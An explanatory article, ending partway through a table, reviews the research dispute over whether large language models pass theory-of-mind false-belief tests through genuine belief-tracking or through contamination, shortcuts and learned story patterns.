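# Disputes over how to test theory of mind in large language models

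## What do theory-of-mind tests measure, and what was claimed about language models?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and other mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from them. People use it when they see a neighbour patting her pockets at a locked door and conclude that she wants her keys and thinks she has them. Developmental psychologists have spent more than four decades studying when children acquire this ability, very often using short stories about a character who is wrong about something. Researchers have also given such stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Early models did badly, but in early 2023 a model gave correct answers for nearly all the stories, and researchers have disagreed ever since about what passing these tests shows.

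The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because mental states are not directly observable and inferring them can help predict what others will do. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of an actor struggling to reach bananas, then let her choose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had grasped what the actor wanted, but they also offered another explanation, that an animal familiar with similar sequences could pick the picture that completes the sequence without considering anyone's purpose. A similar doubt now applies to language models, whose basic training consists of completing sequences.

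The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators also saw that an observer can sometimes predict behavior without considering beliefs. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates this with a piece of chocolate. An observer who knows the chocolate is in the basket can predict that a hungry animal will search there. Predicting from the facts and predicting from the searcher's beliefs give different answers only when the searcher is mistaken about where the chocolate is.

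### The two classic tasks

Psychologists built the false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something the reader knows to be false, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do.

In the unexpected-contents task, a misleading container causes the mistaken belief. For example, a girl opens an egg box, finds marbles in it and closes it. Her brother, who has never looked inside, walks in. The question is what he will think the box holds, and the right answer is eggs. Josef Perner, Susan Leekam and Heinz Wimmer devised the task in the 1980s, and psychologists often call it the Smarties task, after the sweets whose tube they used as the container.

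Wimmer and Perner published the slightly older unexpected-transfer task in 1983. In their story, a mother moves her son Maxi's chocolate while he is out of the room. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified the task into the version that most people know, the Sally–Anne test. Sally leaves a marble in her basket and goes out, Anne moves it to her own box, and Sally returns. The experimenters asked each child where Sally would look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally has no way of knowing that the marble was moved. They also asked where the marble really was and where it had been at the beginning. Every child answered both of these control questions correctly, so forgetting could not explain a wrong answer about Sally. Of the 27 typically developing children, whose average age was about four and a half,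 23 passed on both trials.

### Why a child's pass counts as evidence

Passing a false-belief test is informative largely because of how younger children fail it. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that preschoolers move from below chance to above chance, across countries and many variations of the task. Three-year-olds score below chance because they tend to say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is, rather than guessing. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True Belief Control Tasks Difficult?* reports that children under four systematically fail the false-belief story but pass the true-belief control, a minimally changed version in which the character's belief is correct (Maxi stays and watches his mother move the chocolate). Poor memory or a misread question doesn't seem to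 explain the failures either. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, found that younger three-year-olds still answered wrongly when they remembered the essential facts and the experimenters had tried to rule out a misreading. A child who later starts to answer correctly has apparently learned to distinguish what Maxi believes from what is true.

Whether that inference is sound depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychological tests for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. In one influential account, which goes back to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, testers state which other abilities and behaviours should accompany the ability, then check whether test scores correlate with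 measures of those. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends this approach for language models. The false-belief task has a fair amount of support of this kind, all of it from children. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science links the age at which children master the task to their friendships, their lying and deception, and their strategies for persuading others.

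A child needs more than theory of mind to pass the Sally–Anne test. Bloom and German point out that she has to follow two characters through a story, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both the old and the new location, and distinguish "where will Sally look" from "where should Sally look". She also has to override the sensible default assumption that people's beliefs are true. A failure is therefore hard to interpret. Three-year-olds also fail a version that uses a photograph instead of a belief, in which the experimenter takes a picture of a scene, changes the scene and asks what the picture shows. Bloom and German think a pass is informative, and they wrote that success by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be big news. Psychologists could also safely assume that a preschooler had not read the research literature on the test.

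The standard reading of these tests is disputed even for children. The psychologist William Fabricius argues that children between four and six use a simple rule: a character who has seen everything will act successfully, and one who has missed something will go wrong. This rule gives the right answer in false-belief stories but the wrong one in many true-belief stories, such as those where the character leaves the room but nothing relevant changes. Children who have just mastered false-belief tasks begin to fail stories like these. In *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) attribute the failures to the oddness of asking a child such a trivial question. They made the question more natural by putting two characters in one story, one right and one mistaken. Children using Fabricius's rule should answer correctly about only one of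 the two characters, yet among children who had passed a false-belief screening, every age group scored at least 75% on the true-belief questions. This result favours the standard account, though the deciding analysis was formally exploratory, and Rakoczy and Schidelko allow that some children may have the concept of belief and still sometimes fall back on the simpler rule.

### How a language model takes the test

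A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text by adjusting its internal numbers so that, at each point, the token that actually follows becomes more probable. They usually then tune it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing the text.

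An experimenter can test a language model by giving it a story and the beginning of a sentence, then letting it continue. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, explains that the wording of that beginning matters. After "The bag contains", a model might well continue with "some" or "a lot of", which doesn't yet identify the contents. After "The bag is full of", the next word more or less has to name them. The experimenter scores that word and can also check how much probability the model gave to it and to the competing answer.

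Because language models are trained on so much text, their training data may include test items or close variants of them. This problem, called contamination, does not arise with preschoolers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test items as contamination, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models work, describes experiments in which masked or otherwise altered copies raised scores almost as much as unaltered ones. False-belief stories are an obvious candidate for contamination because Bloom and German estimated that there were already hundreds of articles and chapters about them in 2000, and such articles tend to retell the story along with the answer.

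### The claim of February 2023

In the preprint that set off the dispute, Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford University, guarded against this by using new stories, since the classic ones might have been in the models' training data. Research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote 40 of them, 20 of each type. In one, a woman called Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. Kosinski gave GPT-3.5, OpenAI's newest model in the study, the story with three separate continuations for it to complete, and reset its memory after each. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, and the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. In the second, she believes the bag is full of something, and it gave "chocolate" 99%. Kosinski worried that the word "believes" might hint at a mistake, so the third continuation said instead that Sam is delighted to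 have found the bag because she loves eating a certain food. The model gave "chocolate" 82% and "popcorn" 14%.

Kosinski also fed the model stories one sentence at a time. In a transfer story, after John put a cat in a basket, the probability the model assigned to him later looking for it there rose to 80%. It fell to 10% when Mark moved the cat to a box while John watched, and rose again when John put it back. When Mark moved the cat again while John was away, the model still predicted that John would look in the basket. Kosinski also shuffled the words of one story of each type 10,000 times. GPT-3.5 produced the right pattern of answers for 3% of the scrambled contents stories and 11% of the scrambled transfer stories, where picking between the two words at random would give 12.5%. Word frequencies alone therefore do not explain the scores. The test does not rule out that the model relied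 on patterns in how such stories run from sentence to sentence, because shuffling destroys those too.

Kosinski compared nine models on all 40 stories. Each story came in two versions, with the correct and incorrect answers swapped, and a model solved a story only if it got all three continuations right in both versions. Random guessing between two words would solve about one story in 64. The smaller models solved almost none, while GPT-3.5 solved every transfer story and 85% of the contents stories. Kosinski compared these scores with published averages for children and concluded that GPT-3.5 performed like a nine-year-old. A revision in March 2023 added GPT-4 and changed several of the comparisons.

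| Model | Released | February 2023 preprint | March 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-001) | 2020 | about 30%, below five-year-olds | about 40%, like children of three and a half |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | January 2022 | 70%, like seven-year-olds | 70%, like six-year-olds |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | November 2022 | 93%, like nine-year-olds | 90%, like seven-year-olds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not included | 95% |

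The age equivalents are the least reliable part of these results. GPT-3.5's score hardly changed between February and March, but its equivalent age dropped by two years in Kosinski's revision. The February figures for children came from a 2012 study in which five-year-olds scored 43%. Baron-Cohen and colleagues had tested somewhat younger typically developing children on the Sally–Anne test, and 85% of them passed. A model's equivalent age therefore depends a good deal on which children it is compared with. The models and children were also tested differently. Kosinski argued that the models' test was in some ways harder, because they had no puppets or pictures to help them and had to supply an answer, while children often choose between two. The rise from almost nothing to more than 90% on the same stories does not depend on any of these comparisons with children.

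Kosinski thought theory of mind was a plausible by-product of language training, because ordinary text is full of people with different beliefs, some of them false, and a model that keeps track of those beliefs will predict the next word better. He saw no sign that anyone had deliberately built the ability in, and wrote only that it "may have" emerged. He also considered that GPT-3.5 might have solved the stories without theory of mind, by using some unknown regularity in language. He argued that the psychologists who designed the tasks had presumably missed that regularity too. If a machine can pass this way, he asked, "how can we be sure that humans cannot do so, too?"

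So readers face a dilemma: either language models that pass have theory of mind, or something like it, or the tests do not measure it and decades of research on children need another look. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, the psychologist Ullman (2023) made small changes to the stories, and GPT-3.5 failed. Ullman then rejected the dilemma itself, and read Kosinski as accepting that models have the ability. The later version of Kosinski's study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, added true-belief controls, and GPT-4 scored 75%.

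Critics have raised three objections to claims that language models have theory of mind. A model may pass a test because the stories or their patterns were in its training data. A test that psychologists validated on people may not measure the same ability in a language model. And describing a model's answers with words for human mental states, such as "understands" and "believes", may mislead people about what the model is doing.

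## Do models pass because they have seen the tests or can use shortcuts?

A language model could pass a false-belief task without theory of mind in four ways. Its training data may include the story itself and its answer. Or the data may include only similar stories, and the model may have learned their usual plot, in which someone leaves, an object moves, and the person comes back and looks in the old place. Developers may also have trained the model on the specific items it failed, which raises its scores without changing how it solves the task. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, call this "training away". Finally, the test items may contain a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer without the ability being tested.

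Newly written stories remove only the risk that the model has seen the exact text. A new story about a bag of popcorn still follows the old plot, and its writer may build in the old shortcuts without noticing. New stories also do little to prevent training away, because developers may already have trained the model on close variants, and may train it on the new stories after the first test. Verbatim copies are unlikely to explain Kosinski's results, because a research assistant wrote his false-belief stories in August 2021 and the models he tested had learned from data collected before September 2021. The dispute has mostly been about the other three possibilities.

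### Ullman's altered stories

Ullman altered two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each. One is about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the other is about a cat that Mark moves while John is away. After most of the changes, Sam or John should no longer be mistaken. Ullman then tested GPT-3.5 by Kosinski's procedure, with two sentences to complete for each story. One used "believes" or "thinks", and the other was about what Sam loves eating or where John will look. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer, which is "chocolate" for the bag and the original location for the cat.

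| Change to the story | After "believes" or "thinks" | After the other continuation |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her the bag holds popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
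| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 favoured the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was the transparent bag with the sentence about what Sam loves eating, where the model favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. Ullman originally reported an error there too, but traced it to an accidental double space in his prompt. With the extra space, the model favoured "chocolate" again, so its answer in this case was unstable.

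Some of these alterations provide stronger evidence than others. If Sam cannot read, she has no reason to expect either chocolate or popcorn, so the model's mistake is assigning "chocolate" a 98% probability. John might also walk towards the glass chest where he left the cat before he notices that it has moved, although Ullman found that the errors persisted when the story had John look carefully around the room. The question about Mark doesn't have this ambiguity, because he put the cat in the box himself. Ullman suggests that a model trained on many Sally–Anne stories may have learned the pattern that people look for things where they aren't, and may apply it to whichever character the question names.

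Ullman uses an analogy with multiplication to explain why eight failures on two stories matter despite dozens of passes. Suppose a machine answers 100 easy problems such as 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be wrong to average these results and conclude that it multiplies with 99% accuracy, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers and never learned a general method. The argument holds as long as the harder problem requires nothing except the method, but a person who knows how to multiply can still get 213 × 261 wrong when working it out mentally.

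### Kosinski's controls

Kosinski responded by revising his 40 tasks in the version published in 2024 and expanding each to eight scenarios: the false-belief story, three true-belief controls and, as before, reversed copies of all four with the answers swapped. Each scenario had one prompt about the facts and one about the character's belief, and a model solved a task only if it got all 16 prompts right. He also replaced the prompt "She believes that the bag is full of" with one in which Sam calls a friend to say she has just found a bag, and the model fills in what she says it is full of.

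The controls catch simple shortcuts. The table shows how three rules would do on the belief prompts for the popcorn bag.

| Scenario | Right answer | Always repeat the label | The character is always wrong | Always name the real contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label says "chocolate", Sam doesn't look inside | chocolate | right | right | wrong |
| Sam looks inside first | popcorn | wrong | wrong | right |
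| Label correctly says "popcorn" | popcorn | right | wrong | right |
| A cousin tells Sam to ignore the label | popcorn | wrong | wrong | right |
| Total, with the reversed copies | | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

None of these rules solves the task. William Fabricius argues that children use another rule, which is that anyone who hasn't seen something will get it wrong. That rule also fails on the controls, because Sam is right about the correctly labelled bag without having looked inside.

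GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after Kosinski revised the stories, and 20% after he also added the true-belief controls. GPT-4 fell much less, from 95% to 75% after both changes, solving 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks.

The scoring makes the gap between the two models look wider than it is. If a model had the same, independent chance of getting each prompt right, it would need about 98% accuracy per prompt to solve 75% of tasks, and about 90% to solve 20%. These figures are only illustrations, because real errors are unlikely to be independent. But scoring each prompt separately would be worse, because a model that always named the real contents, as three-year-olds tend to, would get 14 of the 16 prompts (88%) right without ever attributing a false belief to anyone.

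Kosinski also objected directly to Ullman's choice of two tasks out of 40. He argued that a few failed tasks do not show that a model can solve none, or what share it can solve. He added that a model can fail for irrelevant reasons, as underprivileged children once failed an intelligence-test item because they didn't know what a regatta was. GPT-3.5, he suggested, might not have understood transparency.

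The reply about swans is a fair point about sampling, but in Kosinski's own systematic test, GPT-3.5 failed two thirds of the tasks it had otherwise solved once the controls were added. That is roughly what one would expect from Ullman's argument. Only two of Ullman's eight alterations involve transparency. Kosinski has a stronger case with GPT-4. In the popcorn story, it gave the right answer more than 99% of the time when the cousin had told Sam the truth, and 88.5% of the time when Sam had looked inside. But his controls did not include a transparent container or a question about the person who moved the object.

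He also argued that even if GPT-4 had learned from similar stories, it would need something like theory of mind to adapt the remembered answers to the controls and reversed copies. He regards exposure to such stories as part of his explanation anyway, and points out that children also seem to develop the ability through stories and situations of this kind. On this view, learning the pattern of false-belief stories is a problem only if the model cannot go beyond it. But a model could pass all eight popcorn scenarios by following a rule such as "repeat the label unless the character has looked inside or someone has told her the truth." Experimenters need a different kind of story to tell whether a model is following that rule or working out what Sam believes.

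### Training on the test

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a 2025 letter replying to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues asked for tasks with "radically different patterns", not only new names and objects. They also thought the sudden jump in newer models' scores made it likely that developers had trained or engineered the models to solve theory of mind tasks. They predicted that such models would infer false beliefs too readily, for example by saying that a character is mistaken about the contents of a transparent container.

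GPT-3.5 had already made this error in Ullman's test. The error is good evidence that a model is following the usual plot, but not that anyone deliberately trained it on these tests. A model that had only read hundreds of retellings of the Sally–Anne test might make the same mistake. The jump in scores is also weak evidence of deliberate training, since GPT-4 improved on many tasks unrelated to theory of mind.

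Training a model on the test items it fails would, if successful, remove the errors. Hu and colleagues compare this to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Whenever the program fails a problem, someone adds the answer to the table, so it fails less and less often without having learned to multiply. They think the problem is specific to closed models, which people can use only through the company's own service. Outsiders cannot find out what such a model was trained on, or whether the company has since updated it with items that researchers typed in.

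In 2023, Ullman declined to publish a program for generating altered stories because developers could use its output as training data, and he apologised in a footnote for probably making the problem worse with his own examples. Others did build generators, including ExploreToM, which The Decoder's *Language models still can't pass complex theory of mind tests, Meta shows* describes. When researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.1 8B, on ExploreToM's stories, its score on standard theory-of-mind tests rose by 27 points. The gain carried over to tests that the generator had not produced, so the model did not just memorise answers. The higher score could mean that the model became better at following beliefs or that it learned a pattern the tests share.

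### Patterns that only a machine would find

People who check test items for shortcuts look for the ones that people would use, but a language model might use others, such as a slight tendency for the right answer to share more words with the question. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, call any step that guards against such patterns "machine validation". They surveyed 16 studies that introduced theory-of-mind tests for language models and found that fewer than half included such a check on the finished data. Every study in which a model beat people on some measure had omitted it.

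They then tried one form of the check themselves, training three small, dated models (BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5) on part of a test and scoring them on the rest. These models have between 110 and 250 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and nobody credits them with much social understanding. The small models averaged between 93% and 100% on SimpleToM and BigToM, two tests where large models had done very well. They did far worse on two tests where large models had struggled, scoring 61% on Common-ToM, and 66% and 49% on two kinds of question from FANToM, where guessing between two answers would give 50%.

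SimpleToM and BigToM evidently contain something that is easy to learn. That does not prove that GPT-4 used it, because GPT-4 took the tests without fine-tuning, while the small models were trained on thousands of examples. Soubki and Rambow accept that the two tests may just be easier. Their survey is also small, and they had to guess how people would do on several tests that lacked human scores. Still, the check takes little compute, and a test that BERT can master after some fine-tuning is poor evidence of theory of mind in any other model. The survey did not include Kosinski's 40 tasks, though his reversed stories and true-belief controls serve a similar purpose.

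### Reasoning models on altered stories

The models in Ullman's and Kosinski's studies answered straight away. Since late 2024, companies have also released reasoning models, which they train to write out intermediate steps before answering, usually by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several of them on altered stories. Ullman's originals had been public for years, so the researchers wrote a new story for each of his alterations. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, labels it "Nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. A full score required a correct explanation as well as a correct answer.

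The models did far better than GPT-3.5 had on the altered labels and on trusted testimony. On five of the alterations, worth ten points in total, Claude scored 10, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini each scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5. With its reasoning switched off, Claude scored 7. It first said that Jake would believe the box held Nike shoes, but corrected itself when the experimenters asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new ability. Claude may also have taken the question "why?" as a hint that something was wrong.

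Two alterations put the object where the returning character could see it, either in a transparent container or on top of a piece of furniture. Every model scored zero on both, except that GPT-5 got half marks for the transparent container. In one story, someone moved a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that the owner would look on the chest. This resembles the error Pang and colleagues predicted, in which models infer false beliefs too readily. De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the models cannot picture the scene. The wording may also be at fault, because the new story says that the owner doesn't know what happened while he was away and leaves out Ullman's sentence in which the character looks around the room. A person could reasonably answer "the chest" too. The study gives no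 human scores for comparison, and its table of results omits the question about the person who moved the object.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce figures from a 2025 study that tested slightly older models on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of Sally–Anne-style stories. These figures are harder to explain by the wording of one or two stories. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief questions. The smaller o3-mini scored 62.5% on false-belief questions and 65.5% on true-belief questions with limited reasoning, but 99.5% and 28.5% at its highest reasoning setting. With more reasoning, it came closer to answering as if the character were always wrong. The full o1 model instead improved from 37% to 49% on true-belief questions as its reasoning increased. Still, a test with only false-belief stories would have made these models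 look nearly perfect.

The newest models in these tests, from 2025, therefore handle most of Ullman's alterations. But they may still attribute a false belief to a character who doesn't hold one, especially when the character could learn the truth by looking.

### What open models can show

Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly accessible models, which researchers can download and keep as fixed copies that no company can update after a failure. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 such models from five families to learn how much of people's performance on false-belief tasks could come from language statistics, or which words tend to follow which. They used 192 passages, made from 12 transfer stories by varying whether the character saw the move, whether the last sentence used a word like "thinks", and the order in which the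 story mentioned the two locations.

In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably with what the character knew. The best model chose the right location 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 613 people, who each read one passage, were right 82.7% of the time. Larger models did better, but no model's probabilities fully accounted for how the character's knowledge affected people's answers. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics can produce some sensitivity to beliefs, though less than people have.

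They also found that both models and people are more likely to attribute a false belief when the sentence says that John "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it says he looks for it. The bias in people is about as large as in a typical model. In all eight of Ullman's alterations, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer a higher probability after "believes" or "thinks" than after the other continuation, and the one case it got right was a sentence with neither word. Part of its apparent failure to follow Sam's beliefs may therefore have been a learned association between these verbs and being wrong.

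Some developers also publish copies of a model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can watch a behaviour develop. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed OLMo 2 13B, one of the strongest of the 41 models. Late in training, its accuracy suddenly rose on false-belief passages without "thinks" and at the same time fell on true-belief passages with "thinks". A model that had merely become more likely to name the first location would show both changes. Rivière and colleagues also repeated Ullman's question about the character who moved the object. When the sentence used "thinks", OLMo 2 still tended to predict that this character would look in the first location. It could usually identify where the object was and who had moved it there, but not who had put it in the first location.

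Nobody could have done this work on GPT-5, which is a strong argument for open models. But testing only open models has drawbacks. A fixed copy is safe from later updates, but each new release may have been trained on the published test. Many developers who let people download a model do not publish its training data, so nobody can search it for Sally–Anne stories. A fixed model can also still use shortcuts in the test. The open models in these studies are small, and the best of them scored about as well as GPT-3 had in earlier work, so their failures are weak evidence about the closed models that prompted the strongest claims. Open models are the better choice for studying how an ability develops and what training data contributes to it. To support claims about a particular closed model, researchers still have to test that model, using unpublished stories that depart from the familiar plot,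 each with true-belief controls.

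## Does a test made for people measure the same ability in a model?

Even if a model did well on unpublished stories that depart from the familiar plot, researchers would still disagree about whether it had theory of mind, because they use the term in two ways. Hu and colleagues point out that it can mean the fact that people explain each other's actions by beliefs and desires, or the mental process by which they do so. Researchers who mean the fact check whether a model gives the answers people give, a standard called behaviour matching. Those who mean the process want to know whether the model reaches its answers by the kind of process people use, which is called computation matching.

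Hu and colleagues think this explains much of the conflict between published results. Kosinski counted the stories that GPT-4 solved, which is evidence about its behaviour. Ullman altered the stories to find out how GPT-3.5 arrived at its answers, and its errors suggested that it didn't reach them the way people do. Both findings can be true. But the explanation is incomplete, because if a model fails an altered story that people pass, it hasn't matched their behaviour either. Part of the dispute is therefore about which stories a model has to get right.

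Computation matching is also hard to apply because psychologists disagree about what the human process is. On one account, people have a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and they use it to infer from what someone did what that person must have thought. On another, they imagine themselves in the other person's position. Some psychologists have also proposed that people learn direct links between visible cues and mental states. If that is right, a model that relies on learned patterns could be more like a person than its critics assume.

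### The robot that passes the mirror test

In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows the subject its reflection. If the subject reaches for its own forehead, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who hears about the test and programs a robot to move its arm to its forehead whenever it senses a red dot. When the robot passes, the engineer announces that either the robot recognises itself or the test doesn't measure self-recognition in people. Neither conclusion follows. The test is informative about children because they don't have a built-in rule about red dots like the robot's.

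Kosinski's dilemma about language models has the same form, and Ullman answers it in the same way. He argues that when we judge another mind, we can consider how the answers were probably produced as well as the answers themselves. We have good reason to think that a four-year-old has not absorbed hundreds of retellings of the Sally–Anne test, so the same score can mean different things for a child and a model. Ned Block gave the best-known version of this old philosophical argument in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a limited length. It would talk as well as a person just by looking up replies, and Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process that produces it.

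The reply defeats the dilemma, because it shows that a test can be valid for people and uninformative about a machine. It does not show that language models are like the robot. The engineer knows the robot's rule because she wrote it, but nobody wrote GPT-4's rules. Someone who holds this view might also dismiss any score at all, so we should ask what evidence about how a model produces its answers would change their mind.

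Hu and colleagues favour tests of whether a model can apply a principle to a new situation. In one such test, AGENT, a model learns from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge, and is then tested on scenes in which the character can save effort by going through a hole in a barrier. They also recommend BigToM, whose stories vary what a character wants, sees and believes. But after some training, Soubki and Rambow's small models scored above 90% on tests including BigToM, so basing a test on a theory of how people reason about minds doesn't prevent models from using shortcuts.

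Researchers can also look inside a model for something that represents a character's beliefs. One group has found that language models' internal activity carries information about whether a character's belief is true or false. Hu and colleagues warn that such work cannot settle the question alone, because researchers must first decide what would count as representing a belief. A model might also carry the information without using it. The evidence would be more convincing if changing the internal representation of Sally's belief changed the model's predictions about Sally to match. A sceptic who rejected that evidence combined with success in unfamiliar situations would have to explain why weaker evidence is enough for people.

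### Failing for the wrong reasons

A test can also underestimate a model's ability. Every test requires things besides the ability it targets, called auxiliary demands, and Hu and colleagues note that altered stories tend to add more of them. For example, Kosinski suggested that GPT-3.5 failed Ullman's story about the transparent bag because it did not understand transparency.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested explanations like this one. In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say which of the two she loves eating, so guessing would give 50%. They spelled out different steps in the reasoning and collected 20 answers to each version of each story.

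| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the word "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion. GPT-4 apparently failed to infer that someone who looks at a see-through container will know what is inside. When Pi and colleagues changed the last version so that Anna recognised what the label said, GPT-4 scored only 27%, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the improvement.

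Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match patterns but lacked some common sense. However, the missing step is probably not an auxiliary demand, because working out what people know from what they can see is a central part of theory of mind. The version on which GPT-4 succeeded practically states what Anna knows. This suggests that GPT-4 could use a fact about someone's knowledge when the story supplied it, but often could not work it out.

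The wording of a story can mislead a model too. Experimenters usually act out the Sally–Anne test with dolls, and a child can ignore whatever doesn't matter. In a written story, every detail looks like something the writer thought worth mentioning. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the story adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the transparent bag. This is true but irrelevant, and a reader may take it as a hint that Sam must rely on the label. Another story says that a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labelled as video, and then a new engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" leads the reader to expect a confused character. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may be worse than people at disregarding such cues, because developers train them to be cooperative.

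### What happened when people took the same tests

These problems are easier to detect when people take the same test. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B with 1,907 people. The main tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas, and stories involving things like misdirection. Each model took each test 15 times, and about 50 people took each one. The people and all three models did almost perfectly on false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and the stories, but worse on faux pas, where Llama 2 was nearly perfect.

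In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in and calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 usually answered that the story did not give enough information. Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every story right. They concluded that GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to state it, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it not to make claims it could not support.

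Llama 2's success was misleading. In the original test the speaker never knows, so a model that always answers that the speaker didn't know gets full marks. After a reviewer suggested possible bias, Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark implied ignorance, knowledge or neither. People and both GPT models changed their answers accordingly, but Llama 2 did not reliably distinguish the version that implied knowledge from the neutral one. The original test therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order, even though psychologists had validated it on people.

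GPT-4's caution was not obviously a mistake, either. In the reviews published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one reviewer expressed the same doubts as GPT-4 about a similar story involving an apple pie. People averaged 78% on that story, compared with 92% on the story about curtains.

Strachan and colleagues also tested 757 of their participants on new stories that used Ullman's four changes to the cat story. People failed on the two changes in which the character could discover the truth only after returning to the room: the transparent containers and the object left in plain view on top of something. In 2025, the reasoning models that De Haan and colleagues tested failed on the same two changes. Those failures are therefore weak evidence that the models lack an ability people have.

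The models in Strachan and colleagues' study still did worse than people on the altered stories overall. The reviewer who had raised the problem of bias argued that human errors did not excuse the models' errors. People also get multiplication problems wrong, the reviewer said, and what matters is whether they go wrong in the same way as the machine. The reviewer added that the ordinary Sally–Anne test already requires some physical understanding, since Sally cannot see through walls. Strachan and colleagues answered that the failures remain hard to interpret, because a model might be sticking to a familiar script or overlooking the physics. Human scores are needed to check whether an altered story is as trivial as its author thinks, but equal scores would not show that people and models make errors for the same reasons.

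### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Psychologists also assume that someone who can predict what another person will do will use the prediction. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is unsafe for language models. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difference as a gap between knowing and doing.

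In the simplest experiment by Riemer and colleagues, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win adds one point and a loss subtracts one. They measure literal theory of mind by how often the model predicts the partner's move. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the sum over all rounds of *r\** − *r*, where *r\** is the reward for the best possible play and *r* is the reward the model received. Random play adds about one point of regret per round. The table also shows the regret each player would have had if it had always chosen the best reply to its own prediction.

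| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost if it followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
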